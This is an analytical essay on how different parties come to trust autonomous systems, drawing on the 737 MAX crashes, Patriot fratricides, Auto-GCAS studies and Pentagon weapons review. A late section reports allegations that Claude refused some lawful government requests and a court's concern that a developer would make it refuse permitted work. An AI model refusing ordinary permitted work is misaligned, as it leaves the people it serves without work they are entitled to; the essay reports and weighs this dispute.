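Machine learning complicates this division, because some of a car's behavior comes from training data rather than from a written policy. Ryan discusses the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who concluded that it may be unfair to blame designers for actions they couldn't control. Ryan replies that a company that releases a product it can't fully predict remains responsible for the harm. That is a sensible rule for liability, but a passenger can't predict how the car will behave just by trusting the company, because the car can surprise well-meaning engineers too.

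### What the public can see

Most members of the public neither ask for test results, as a commander can, nor watch the machine work, as an operator can. Devitt (2018), in *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, suggests dividing trust between the machine's competence and the integrity of the organization behind it. Engineers and company representatives would have to explain the system honestly to experts such as regulators, and the machine would not have to convey integrity to its users. The public would depend on the regulators to ask good questions.

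Bran Knowles and John Richards made this case most fully in *The Sanction of Authority* (2021). They argued that most efforts to make AI trustworthy wrongly assume that the person trusting it is a user who studies one system and decides whether to depend on it. Members of the public often do not know which AI system they are dealing with, or that they are dealing with one at all. They therefore judge AI as a whole, much as they judge banking or medicine, by whether somebody seems to be in charge of it. Knowles and Richards traced public distrust of AI to the lack of a developed system of regulation that could guarantee its trustworthiness.

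Their remedy requires authorities to write rules for AI and developers to document their systems so that outsiders can audit them. Internal documents are necessary but not sufficient. Authorities must also have the resources to enforce the rules, and the public must be able to see them do it. Hardly any passengers would read the documents, just as hardly any read an airliner's maintenance log, but they would know that somebody with power over the company did. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *AI and trust* reports a related argument by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, that trust in AI needs design and governance and isn't a human trait to project onto machines.

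An advantage of this account is that it explains how people can use a product without trusting its maker. Duenser and Douglas call trust in rules and formal controls "procedural" trust. A passenger may think the taxi company would cut corners whenever it could but still get in because she trusts the permit system. Duenser and Douglas also note the drawback that when controls are strict, people may credit the controls for a company's good behavior and think no better of the company. Ryan's sexist employer has the same problem. Regulation may therefore give the public a reliable company and a regulator they trust, which is probably enough for people to take a taxi.

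Knowles and Richards drew on sociological theory about how people come to trust institutions, but didn't test whether stronger enforcement makes people trust AI more. Enforcement could reduce trust at first, because a regulator who publishes violations gives people things to worry about. People could also trust visible regulation that doesn't deserve it.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has spent much of her career on this last problem. She thinks rebuilding trust is a poor aim, because fraudsters also want more trust. Degli-Esposti and Arroyo adopt her alternative aim of enabling people to trust the trustworthy and distrust the untrustworthy. To do that, people need usable evidence of whether someone is competent, honest and reliable. O'Neill gives the example of a shop that takes back socks its customers don't like. By making itself vulnerable to its customers, the shop gives them more evidence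 than a slogan about quality would.

In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, O'Neill also criticized the targets and audits that British governments had imposed on schools, hospitals and universities. These often led professionals to put the target ahead of the patient or pupil, and they didn't seem to make the public trust the professionals more. The value of enforcement therefore depends on the standards being enforced. A taxi regulator that counted only collisions, for example, would do nothing about the stalled cars that worry the fire chief.

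Degli-Esposti and Arroyo also doubt the value of transparency where one side has most of the power. A newborn, for example, can't audit its parents. A citizen who learns how a police force uses its surveillance software may be better informed but no more able to refuse it. People in that position need those who run the system to be competent, honest and benevolent, and Degli-Esposti and Arroyo look to professional duties of care to make them so.

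### Answers from someone who can give them

People may want to question those responsible for a system as well as know that someone supervises them. Lawyers and philosophers call this answerability, meaning that the people behind a decision owe an account of it to those it affects.

Researchers in Britain explored the idea in four focus groups, where members of the public and professionals discussed autonomous systems in health, finance and the public sector. Answerability helped only in some contexts. Participants often needed answers about what a system would do in the future, and about how the organization's values had shaped it, before they found it trustworthy. The public and the professionals also disagreed about what counts as harm, and UK regulators' expectations were far from clear.

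Four focus groups can show what kinds of questions people ask, but not how common those questions are. Engineers usually design explanations of past decisions, such as why a system refused a loan, and software can produce these, sometimes well. But an answer about the future is partly a prediction and partly a promise. When a patient asks a hospital whether its software will be allowed to cancel her appointment next time, she wants somebody to commit to an answer, and to know whom to complain to if it turns out to be false.

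The disagreement about harm also matters for assurance. If professionals list the harms and the public would have listed different ones, a company can give excellent answers about the listed harms without addressing the public's concerns.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX crashes show that people can die when institutions they trust fail one another. A Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

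Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, mounted farther forward than on earlier 737s, and in some maneuvers they tended to push the nose up. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail, without a command from the pilots. It used only one sensor at a time, although the plane carried two. On both flights a sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the crews lost control. Although MCAS was much simpler than the software in a driverless taxi, it acted on sensor data by itself, and people's lives depended on institutions having checked it.

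The Federal Aviation Administration certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017. US law lets the agency delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who act on the agency's behalf while the manufacturer pays them. This makes sense because Boeing's engineers know its planes best and the agency could hardly hire enough people to do the same work. By the end of the MAX program, the agency had delegated most of the certification plans to Boeing. The House Transportation Committee reported in 2020 that 39 percent of the Boeing employees in this role who answered a 2016 company survey had perceived undue pressure.

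Boeing first designed MCAS to operate only in unusual high-speed maneuvers, but later extended it to lower speeds and let it move the stabilizer about four times as far. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn about the plane didn't know about the extension, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials, though a jury later acquitted the only one charged. Boeing also had money at stake, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training for the MAX.

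So the parties had been trusting rather different things.

| Party | What it had been trusting | What it didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | Boeing and the FAA to tell them about anything that could move the controls | MCAS existed |
| Airlines | Boeing's word that a short computer course was enough for pilots of earlier 737s | The course did not cover MCAS |
| The FAA | Boeing's engineers and technical pilots to disclose what mattered | How far Boeing had extended MCAS |
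| Foreign regulators | The FAA's certification | How little the FAA had understood about MCAS |
| Passengers | The airline, the crew and the belief that regulators check airliners | Almost all of the above |

Hardly anyone in the table trusted MCAS, because hardly anyone knew it existed. This strongly supports the view that people's trust in complex machines is mostly trust in other people. It also fits Baier's account well. She thought that trust involves giving someone discretion over something one cares about, and that its special danger is harm one hasn't noticed yet, because the trusted party can disguise an abuse of that discretion. When American Airlines pilots met Boeing officials a few weeks after the first crash, they were angry that nobody had told them about the system, which isn't how people usually respond to a supplier whose part has merely worn out.

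Devitt cites research suggesting that a single failure of integrity can destroy trust in a way that a single failure of competence does not, and that people generalize from it to other matters. Foreign regulators behaved as one would expect from this. Countries that buy airliners had long accepted most of the FAA's findings about American planes, and the FAA most of theirs, because repeating every test would be wasteful. But China grounded the MAX within a day of the second crash, and the European Union and many others followed while the FAA still insisted that it saw no basis for doing so. The FAA grounded the plane on March 13, three days after the crash. Several months earlier, after the first crash, its own analysts had estimated that an uncorrected MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

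The FAA cleared the redesigned MAX in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors, and pilots have to train for it in a simulator. European and Canadian regulators waited until January 2021, after their own reviews and test flights, and they let crews silence a distracting stall warning by a method the FAA did not allow. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the plane until 2023. These regulators had stopped accepting the FAA's word and examined the evidence themselves, which passengers have never been able to do.

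When American Airlines publicized that relatives of the crew were aboard its first MAX flight after the grounding, it was acting a little like O'Neill's sock shop, since the crew had something to lose. But the gesture was better evidence of honesty than of competence, because before the crashes most Boeing engineers would presumably have put their families on a MAX without hesitation.

The case also shows the limits of the view it supports. Even if Boeing had been completely honest, it could have built a system that depended on one sensor, and a trusted regulator could have missed the flaw. The passengers' trust in aviation regulators was reasonable, given decades of improving safety, but it was misplaced on those two flights. Trust in an institution can be as badly calibrated as trust in a machine, and an institution's competence may be harder to test.

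The FAA has since tried to make its dependence on Boeing easier to check. In 2019 it took back the authority to issue the certificate that each new MAX needs before delivery. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX over Oregon, and investigators found that someone had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place. In September 2025 the agency let Boeing issue the certificates again every other week, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the weeks between.

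## Whose trust is needed, and whose prevails when parties disagree

After the second 737 MAX crash, China grounded the plane while the FAA still let it fly, although both regulators were deciding whether the same aircraft was safe. Parties deciding different questions have even more reason to disagree, yet writers on military AI often treat them as a single audience.

Tate's main example is the 2020 report in which Flournoy, Haines and Chefitz made building trust with both commander and operator the only goal of testing. They worried that the Pentagon's way of testing could keep useful systems out of service. CSET's *Building Trust Through Testing*, a summary from a Georgetown University research center, explains their reasoning that better testing increases trust and more trust speeds up deployment. CSET's *Former national security leaders want DOD to work more collaboratively* reports that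 Flournoy said the Pentagon's AI systems won't be useful without trust.

Tate separated the commander's need for assurance from the operator's need for appropriate reliance, and grouped the official who buys the system with the commander. Tate also added two other audiences, Congress and the public. The Pentagon wants Congress to find the funding justified and the public to believe that the system serves national security within acceptable ethical limits.

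Tate is slightly unfair to the 2020 report, which does distinguish the decision to deploy a system from the decision to delegate tasks to it. But the report offers the same remedy for both, relevant data in an easily understood form, even though the two decisions can require different data. For example, a commander deciding whether to send a mine-hunting drone into a harbor can use its overall detection rate, but the operator watching the drone's screen needs to know which kinds of seabed make it miss mines.

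### What each party decides

| Party | Decision | Evidence the party can use | Cost of too much trust | Cost of too little trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Whether to use the system now, and when to override it | Training, displays, experience with the system | An error that she could have stopped goes through | She does worse alone than with help |
| Commander | Whether to send the system on a mission, and in what mode | Test summaries, reports from units, legal advice | The system fails on a mission beyond its abilities | People do dangerous work that a machine could have done |
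| Tester or certifier | Whether the evidence supports the claims | Raw results, incident records, access to the system | A hidden flaw reaches every user | A good system waits for tests that nobody needs |
| Regulator | Whether to permit use, and within what limits | Assurance cases, audits, accident records | Harm spreads under an official permit | People keep using a more dangerous alternative |
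| Developer | Whether to release the system, to whom and on what terms | Design records, internal tests, customer reports | Customers use it for things it can't do | A useful product stays on the shelf |
| Public, including bystanders | Whether to use, support or avoid the system, if they have a choice | News, visible behavior, the regulator's reputation | People accept a danger they haven't noticed | People reject a useful system or react badly to it |

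Many of these harms fall on someone other than the party that made the mistake. In March 2015 a Black Hawk helicopter crashed in fog and darkness over the Gulf of Mexico, killing four Louisiana guardsmen and seven Marines. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2017), a set of slides on air safety, reports that the crew became disoriented shortly after takeoff and set up the automatic hover but engaged it far too late. The Marines in the back could not engage it themselves. The slides present the delay as a case of distrust, though the disoriented crew may also have run out of time.

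Testers have to judge other people's trust in a machine as well as the machine itself. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on developmental testing, lists calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the areas testers should examine while developers can still change the design cheaply. If a tester finds that a machine meets its specification but that its operators trust it too much, the commander needs to hear both findings.

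### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a US Army air-defense system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them, and can fire either with its crew's approval or automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 23, a battery near the Kuwaiti border mistook a returning British Tornado jet for a missile that homes in on radars, and killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. On April 2, another unit fired at what its equipment reported as a ballistic missile and killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18.

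A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that the Army had trained its operators to trust the system's software. The crews' procedures were largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack that came too fast for people to sort out. But in Iraq the system engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. A British board of inquiry found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Its training had covered generic threats rather than the ones it would meet in Iraq, and had not focused on recognizing false alarms.

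The same training could be right for one war and wrong for another. If Patriot mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile (a made-up rate), 41,000 sorties would produce about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. If a crew fired at all 13, about 31 percent of its targets would be friendly aircraft. In an attack by 500 missiles, with the same friendly traffic, that share would be less than 1 percent.

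The Army's confidence went back to the Gulf War of 1991, when television viewers watched Patriots apparently destroy Iraqi Scud missiles. President George H. W. Bush said Patriots had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds they engaged. The Army later reduced its claim to more than 70 percent success in Saudi Arabia and more than 40 percent in Israel. In 1992 Congress's auditors found the strongest evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 percent of engagements. Nobody had collected the data needed to establish the true rate, which may have been higher. But the Army had far more subjective trust in Patriot than objective trust. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system for decades, thought its apparent success in 1991 had encouraged a nearly blind faith in the technology.

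Hawley reported that operational tests had revealed the misclassification problem well before the war, and the task force found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many training exercises. In Hawley's account, the Army had neglected the crew's side of the system. Supervising a machine that is nearly always right is difficult, and crews had mostly practiced routine drills. Tate's third condition for trustworthiness, that people will dependably use the system correctly, had received much less attention than the hardware.

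The second shootdown also involved a misunderstanding about the machine's mode. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready in case they were needed. The system was set to fire automatically, so it fired once they were ready.

Main, Williams and White had no say in how the batteries operated, and they could hardly avoid airspace that their missions required them to cross. A bystander who loses trust in an autonomous weapon may also become a danger to its operators. Within days of the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

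All these parties could have used one number, the rate at which Patriot mistook friendly aircraft for missiles, which counts in favor of Flournoy and her co-authors. But each party would have used it differently. A commander might have taken batteries out of automatic mode, an operator would have needed practice at spotting doubtful tracks, and aircrews would have wanted routes that kept them clear of the batteries. A test report that satisfied the commander about Patriot's ability to hit missiles would have given the aircrews almost no information about their own risk of being shot down.

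### The collision-avoidance studies

Several groups gave researchers their views of the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS. The system compares a fighter's projected path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot. It is meant to save pilots who are disoriented, overloaded or unconscious.

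The developers ranked three principles for the system: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions, in that order. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes how they worked out what would impede a pilot. Test pilots flew toward terrain, pulled up when they felt they had to, and rated their anxiety. The tests showed that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. But even an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to respond reliably to a warning. Any warning early enough to be useful would therefore annoy pilots, so the developers had the system fly the recovery itself.

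Niedober and colleagues studied the engineers. Koltai, Ho and colleagues studied the test pilots in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*. After the system entered service, a team from the Air Force's research laboratory followed the line pilots, who fly F-16s in ordinary squadrons. Lyons (2021) summarizes three years of that work in *Trust Research in AFRL*.

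| Group | Sample | Main grounds for trust | Reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 15 surveyed, 12 of them interviewed | Test data | Rose, but ended slightly too low |
| Test pilots | 15 took part, 11 charted their trust | Their own flights and the lack of false alarms | Rose, but ended slightly too low |
| Managers | Sampled, number not given | Not reported | Left for a later paper |
| Line pilots, year 1 | 142 surveyed, 168 interviewed | The testers' reputation and an early save | Moderate at best, and highly variable |
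| Line pilots, year 2 | 100 surveyed, 131 interviewed | Performance, and stories of saves | Moderate to high |
| Line pilots, year 3 | 77 surveyed, 103 interviewed | Well-known saves and growing familiarity | Very high |

The "slightly too low" finding comes from a chart on which engineers and test pilots marked their trust and the system's capability, with a diagonal line representing a perfect match. The chart therefore shows whether they thought their trust matched the capability they saw, not whether it matched the system's measured performance. Many had also helped to develop or test Auto-GCAS, and Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the pilots in its favor. The line-pilot figures come from separate yearly samples that shrank over time, and Lyons's slides describe the levels of trust in words, without scores.

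Even so, the groups had different reasons for trusting the system. Engineers trusted tests showing that it would prevent 98 percent of such collisions. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) found that test pilots cared most about avoiding false alarms. A video of the system saving a student was the turning point for line pilots. In the first year, line pilots knew little about Auto-GCAS, and some units flew with it switched off. About 10 percent of them had experienced an activation that year, and about 34 percent had in the third, so most still depended on what others told them.

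Koltai and colleagues found gossip that the system had failed on aircraft that crashed, although none of those aircraft had it. Test reports would have convinced an engineer that the rumor was false, but squadron pilots were more likely to believe another pilot. The test pilots said they too were more likely to trust a new technology if a fellow pilot presented it.

The groups agreed on many points. When asked how much automation they would accept on a ten-level scale, 80 percent of the engineers and 64 percent of the test pilots chose level seven, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did. Only 46 percent of the engineers predicted that the pilots would choose level seven, although Niedober and colleagues credit the engineers with understanding the pilots.

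Pilots disagreed about whether a pair of arrowheads on the cockpit display, which move together as a recovery approaches, should be on by default. Developmental test pilots generally wanted the cue off because others might use it to fly closer to the ground, while operational test pilots generally wanted it on because it helped pilots anticipate the machine. One test pilot admitted that Auto-GCAS already made him more comfortable flying lower. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) also found that the cue could change how line pilots flew. By the third year, pilots used it in training and operations for strafing, when they dive at targets on the ground. Lyons lists this use among the signs of trust, but it comes close to what the developmental test pilots had feared.

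Less is known about the managers. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) confirms that the researchers sampled them, and according to the two earlier papers, the managers' results were to be reported later. But the system's history shows how much their decisions mattered. Development began in 1984, American funding ran out in 1996, and Sweden helped keep the work going. In 2003 the Secretary of Defense ordered the services to halve their accidents. A later study found that fighter units could reach that goal only with Auto-GCAS, and the system entered service in 2014.

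Money was scarce partly because combat systems usually took priority over safety systems. Some people in the Air Force also believed that crashing into the ground "weeds out the weak." Those who controlled the budget could therefore delay the system for decades, while pilots bore the risk. Once it was in service, pilots gained some control because they could switch it off.

### What officers say about AI

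Recent surveys of officers cover systems most of them haven't used. In 2023 Paul Lushenko, an Army officer and researcher, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. He used a conjoint design, showing them imaginary systems with randomly varied features to estimate how much each feature mattered. Their trust depended on technical features such as the degree of human oversight, on how effective the system seemed, and on international oversight. He also reported that officers may support adopting AI systems they don't trust, which he called a "trust paradox".

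An officer may doubt a system and still want it because an opponent has one, so support without trust isn't very surprising in a commander. The result on international oversight is more surprising, because oversight isn't a feature of the machine. That result suggests that these officers were partly judging institutions.

Jai Galliott and Austin Wyatt surveyed nearly 1,000 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2019. The trainees became less willing to deploy alongside robots as the robots' independence in using force increased. Both surveys measured attitudes to descriptions of such weapons, and the Auto-GCAS studies suggest how much those attitudes might change over a few years and after people see a convincing video. The respondents in both surveys were people who might command or work beside the weapons. Civilians near a target would probably weigh the same features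 differently.

### Four rules for settling disagreements

When the parties disagree, one option is to give the decision to whoever will have to answer for the result. This matches Tate's idea of assurance, and it discourages carelessness if that person really does have to answer. But responsibility is often shared. A commander answers for ordering an attack, an operator for carrying it out, and a developer for the system it sold.

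Another approach is to let those who bear the risk decide. This would have given the coalition's aircrews a say over Patriot, and it respects people's usual freedom to choose which dangers they accept. But it is hard to apply to large groups. Nobody can poll every driver on a freeway, and one nervous driver shouldn't be able to ban driverless cars. Someone usually has to represent the people at risk, and may do it badly.

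A third rule is to defer to whoever has the best evidence. Engineers would then decide whether Auto-GCAS could prevent crashes, and pilots would decide whether it got in their way. The rule works well for questions of fact, but it can't settle whether an army should use a weapon that works. The best-informed party is also often the developer, which has a commercial interest in the decision.

The last rule gives each party a veto. This protects people whom the others might ignore, but every extra veto blocks some sound systems. For example, each party might approve 90 percent of sound systems and 20 percent of unsound ones, judging independently of the others.

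| Approvals required | Sound systems that pass | Unsound systems that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% |
| 3 | 73% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 53% | Less than 0.01% |

Requiring three approvals seems worthwhile because it stops nearly all the unsound systems while rejecting about a quarter of the sound ones. Requiring six would reject nearly half the sound ones. But the benefit depends on the parties judging independently. If all three read the same misleading summary, the second and third approvals may add almost no protection, just as one mechanic's mistake can disable both engines of an airliner.

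### The Pentagon's senior review

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It doesn't ban weapons that select and attack targets without further human input, but many of them need a special review by senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service.

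Three officials must approve at each stage. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Before a weapon enters service, the officials must be satisfied that it has performed reliably in realistic tests, that operators have suitable training and procedures, and that lawyers have reviewed it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for an urgent military need, but not the legal review.

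The arrangement mostly matches who is responsible for what. The reviewers hold named offices, so Congress can ask who approved a weapon and why. A commander who later uses the weapon somewhere unsuitable is still responsible for that use, which is sensible because the reviewers can't foresee every battlefield.

It also gives each of the three officials a veto, but they work in one department and may rely on the same tests and briefings. By the arithmetic above, a fourth official from that department might add less protection than one outside expert with access to the raw data. Testers have the best evidence about how a weapon performs, but they don't have a vote. They can inform the reviewers, who may still judge the evidence good enough or, in an emergency, never see it.

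The people most at risk have the least say. The vice chairman can speak for American troops, and the legal review covers the protection of civilians, but no participant represents an ally's pilots or the residents of a town near the target. Giving those residents a veto over weapons in wartime would be unworkable, but it would be easier to appoint a reviewer whose only job was to argue for them.

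Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including certain defensive systems that a person supervises, such as those that protect an occupied base from sudden or overwhelming attacks. Patriot would probably qualify in many of its uses, even though it killed three friendly airmen. The exemption is reasonable because a base under missile attack needs a fast defense, but a weapon that protects the people on the base can still endanger someone flying past.

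### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The directive assumes that the department will decide how to use its own weapons. In 2026 Anthropic, an AI developer, claimed part of that decision. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 and supplied its AI model, Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

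Anthropic's two limits rest on different kinds of distrust. The company argued that today's most advanced models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, which is a doubt about the machine. It also objected that mass surveillance could threaten Americans' privacy, which is a worry about what people would do with a machine that works well.

The Pentagon, in turn, doubted whether Claude would carry out lawful tasks when commanders needed it to. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to the department, reports that, according to the court record, Claude refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Anthropic developed a version for national security work, Claude Gov, but kept the two limits. A later disagreement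 over a sensitive overseas operation added to the department's doubts.

Negotiations failed. In February President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and in early March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. Thubron, in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*, reports that defense contractors then had to certify that they weren't using Claude in military work. Anthropic was reportedly the first American company to be designated a supply-chain risk.

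The Pentagon had relied on two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company in the case involving the law that focuses on adversaries who might sabotage government systems. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that she called the designation "unlawful retaliation."

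On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law, which covers a wider range of conduct. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary and permitted by contract. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

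Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the ruling "completely validates the Department's position" and that the department would never compromise on national security. Anthropic said it respectfully disagreed, remained confident in its position and was considering further review. The ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring contractors from using it in their work for the department. It did not bar Claude from the rest of the government, and Lin's decision stayed in effect.

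Each side's responsibilities support part of its position. The department has to answer for military operations, and a commander can't base plans on software that may refuse a lawful order for reasons chosen by a company. But Anthropic has to answer for selling a product for a use it believes the product can't handle safely. Similarly, an engine maker that refused to certify an engine for longer flights would be doing its job, even if the airline disagreed.

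Thubron reports that when the appeals court refused to suspend the designation earlier in the case, it weighed Anthropic's likely harm, which it described as mainly financial, against wartime procurement. That comparison covers only the two parties in the lawsuit. Troops who might depend on Claude also have a stake, as do Americans it might be used to watch and civilians an autonomous weapon might mistake for soldiers, and these groups don't all want the same thing.

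Evidence could settle some of the dispute about weapons. Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails, but less about the missions. Independent testers could measure how often Claude misidentifies targets and refuses legitimate requests, and both sides ought to accept the results of a well-run test. No test could settle the dispute about surveillance, because greater accuracy might make mass surveillance more objectionable.

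Each side used its veto when Anthropic kept its limits and the Pentagon stopped using Claude. The courts were deciding whether the Pentagon could make its contractors stop using Claude too. The appeals court's decision makes a developer's veto more expensive, because a company that insists on limits can lose business from its customers' military work as well as its own.

A developer's veto also gives the public weak protection. It ends when the Pentagon finds another capable supplier that accepts all lawful uses, and the public can't vote out a company that sets its limits badly. If Americans want to rule out mass surveillance by AI, Congress can ban it by law. The ban would bind the Pentagon and every supplier, and "all lawful uses" would then exclude mass surveillance.

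The officials responsible for an autonomous weapon should probably make the final decision on whether to use it, but not on whether it works. If a developer or tester says that the system can't tell a soldier from a civilian, that is a factual claim, and the officials should have to answer it with evidence before they approve the weapon. The people at risk need someone in the review with the time and access to ask what the tests left out. For Patriot in 2003, a British officer with authority to question automatic firing near the Tornados' route home would have been a good start.

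## Does a well-designed system come to be trusted?

Auto-GCAS could already save pilots when it reached ordinary F-16 squadrons, but some units flew with it switched off. Patriot crews had full confidence in a system that mistook friendly aircraft for missiles. Tate gives a general argument for expecting such mismatches between trust and performance, and several decades of experiments provide evidence on whether he is right.

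### Tate's argument against built-in trust

Tate doesn't number his steps, but his argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Makers have built a quality into a product only if design and testing are enough to produce that quality, whoever ends up using the product.
2. The trust worth having is appropriate trust, which people give to a system when it deserves it and withhold when it doesn't.
3. Whether a party comes to trust a system appropriately depends partly on that party's own values, knowledge and experience.
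4. No known design method fixes those in advance.
5. Design and testing are therefore not enough to produce appropriate trust, so nobody can build it in. It takes further deliberate action.

The further action includes training, evidence chosen for each party, and much trial and error with customers and users. Tate contrasts this with building durability into a garment or accuracy into a watch, which makers can do alone in a workshop. A watch that loses a second a month will do so whoever wears it. But its owner may doubt it because her last watch from the same maker kept stopping, and improving the mechanism won't remove that doubt.

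Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Ethics*, give some support to the premise about values, knowledge and experience. They define trust as a person's subjective estimate of how likely a system is to behave as that person prefers. The estimate can be wrong because of the person's skill with numbers, earlier beliefs and experiences, or expectations about what counts as acceptable behavior and good evidence. It can also be wrong because of what the system lets the person observe, the only factor on their list that a designer directly controls.

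The premise about design methods is weaker. Tate wrote in 2021 that no methods "currently exist" for producing trust in advance, which leaves open the possibility that someone will invent one. His conclusion that trust *cannot* be built in is therefore stronger than his premises support.

The argument is also much stronger for operators and the public, whose trust depends on experiences they had before they encountered the machine, than it is for regulators. A regulator's confidence is supposed to depend on evidence, which testing produces. A developer who knows the regulator's standard can plan a test program to meet it, as Boeing did with the 777, and that comes fairly close to building assurance in.

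The National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014) warns, in a passage Lyons and colleagues quote, that certification is necessary but not sufficient for stakeholders to trust advanced systems that adapt or behave unpredictably. The council's committee described trust as something people perceive in a system and establish through evidence and experience. People trust a colleague without having seen her in every situation, because they are confident about how she would behave in an unfamiliar one. The committee thought people would have to come to trust adaptive machines in a similar way, by learning the limits of what a machine will do. These views are the committee's considered judgment rather than experimental results.

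### How much of trust comes from performance

If trust closely followed performance, Tate's argument would matter little in practice, because engineers could gain people's trust by making a machine work well. Researchers have tested many times whether trust follows performance, and several teams have pooled the results in meta-analyses.

The best-known meta-analysis covers trust in robots. Peter Hancock and colleagues found in 2011 that a robot's performance, such as its reliability and failure rate, had the largest influence on trust, as *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021) recounts. Across all the factors they examined, the average correlation with trust was 0.26. In experiments that deliberately changed a factor, the average effect was 0.71 standard deviations, which means that a typical person in the more favorable condition trusted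 the robot more than about three-quarters of the people in the other condition did. The effect is substantial, but the two groups still overlapped considerably.

Hancock's team at first found no significant link between trust and users' characteristics, such as personality or earlier experience. *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation* reports that a later meta-analysis by Schaefer and colleagues did find that users' characteristics matter for trust in automation. A newer meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues again found that the robot matters more than the person, but also found significant human factors.

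None of these results gives a fixed share of trust that comes from performance. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, 193 people worked with automated advice of high or low reliability. Average trust scores were 3.14 for the more reliable version and 2.30 for the less reliable one. Reliability accounted for about 26 percent of the variation in trust, leaving aside the effect of the other feature the researchers varied. That share would have been smaller if the two versions had been closer in reliability, and probably also among people who never saw the advice.

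Trust doesn't always follow reliability, even in a laboratory. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, 80 people rated their trust from 0 to 100 as they worked through several blocks of a task with automation that became more reliable for one group and less reliable for the other. If trust had followed reliability, the two groups' ratings should have moved apart, but they didn't differ significantly at any stage. A study of this size might have missed a small difference, but probably not a large one.

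Poor performance may prevent trust more effectively than good performance produces it. Razin and Alexander report that users can't establish trust in a system that performs below a threshold, which falls between 70 and 85 percent depending on the task.

Zhu and colleagues write that the characteristics of a specific AI system play only a minor role in people's trust, and that factors such as regulation, general uncertainty about AI, its effect on jobs, and familiarity matter more. This seems to contradict the meta-analyses, but the two findings concern different people. Volunteers in robot experiments watch a particular machine succeed or fail, while most members of the public have only a general impression of AI. Better engineering is therefore likely to earn operators' trust long before the public's.

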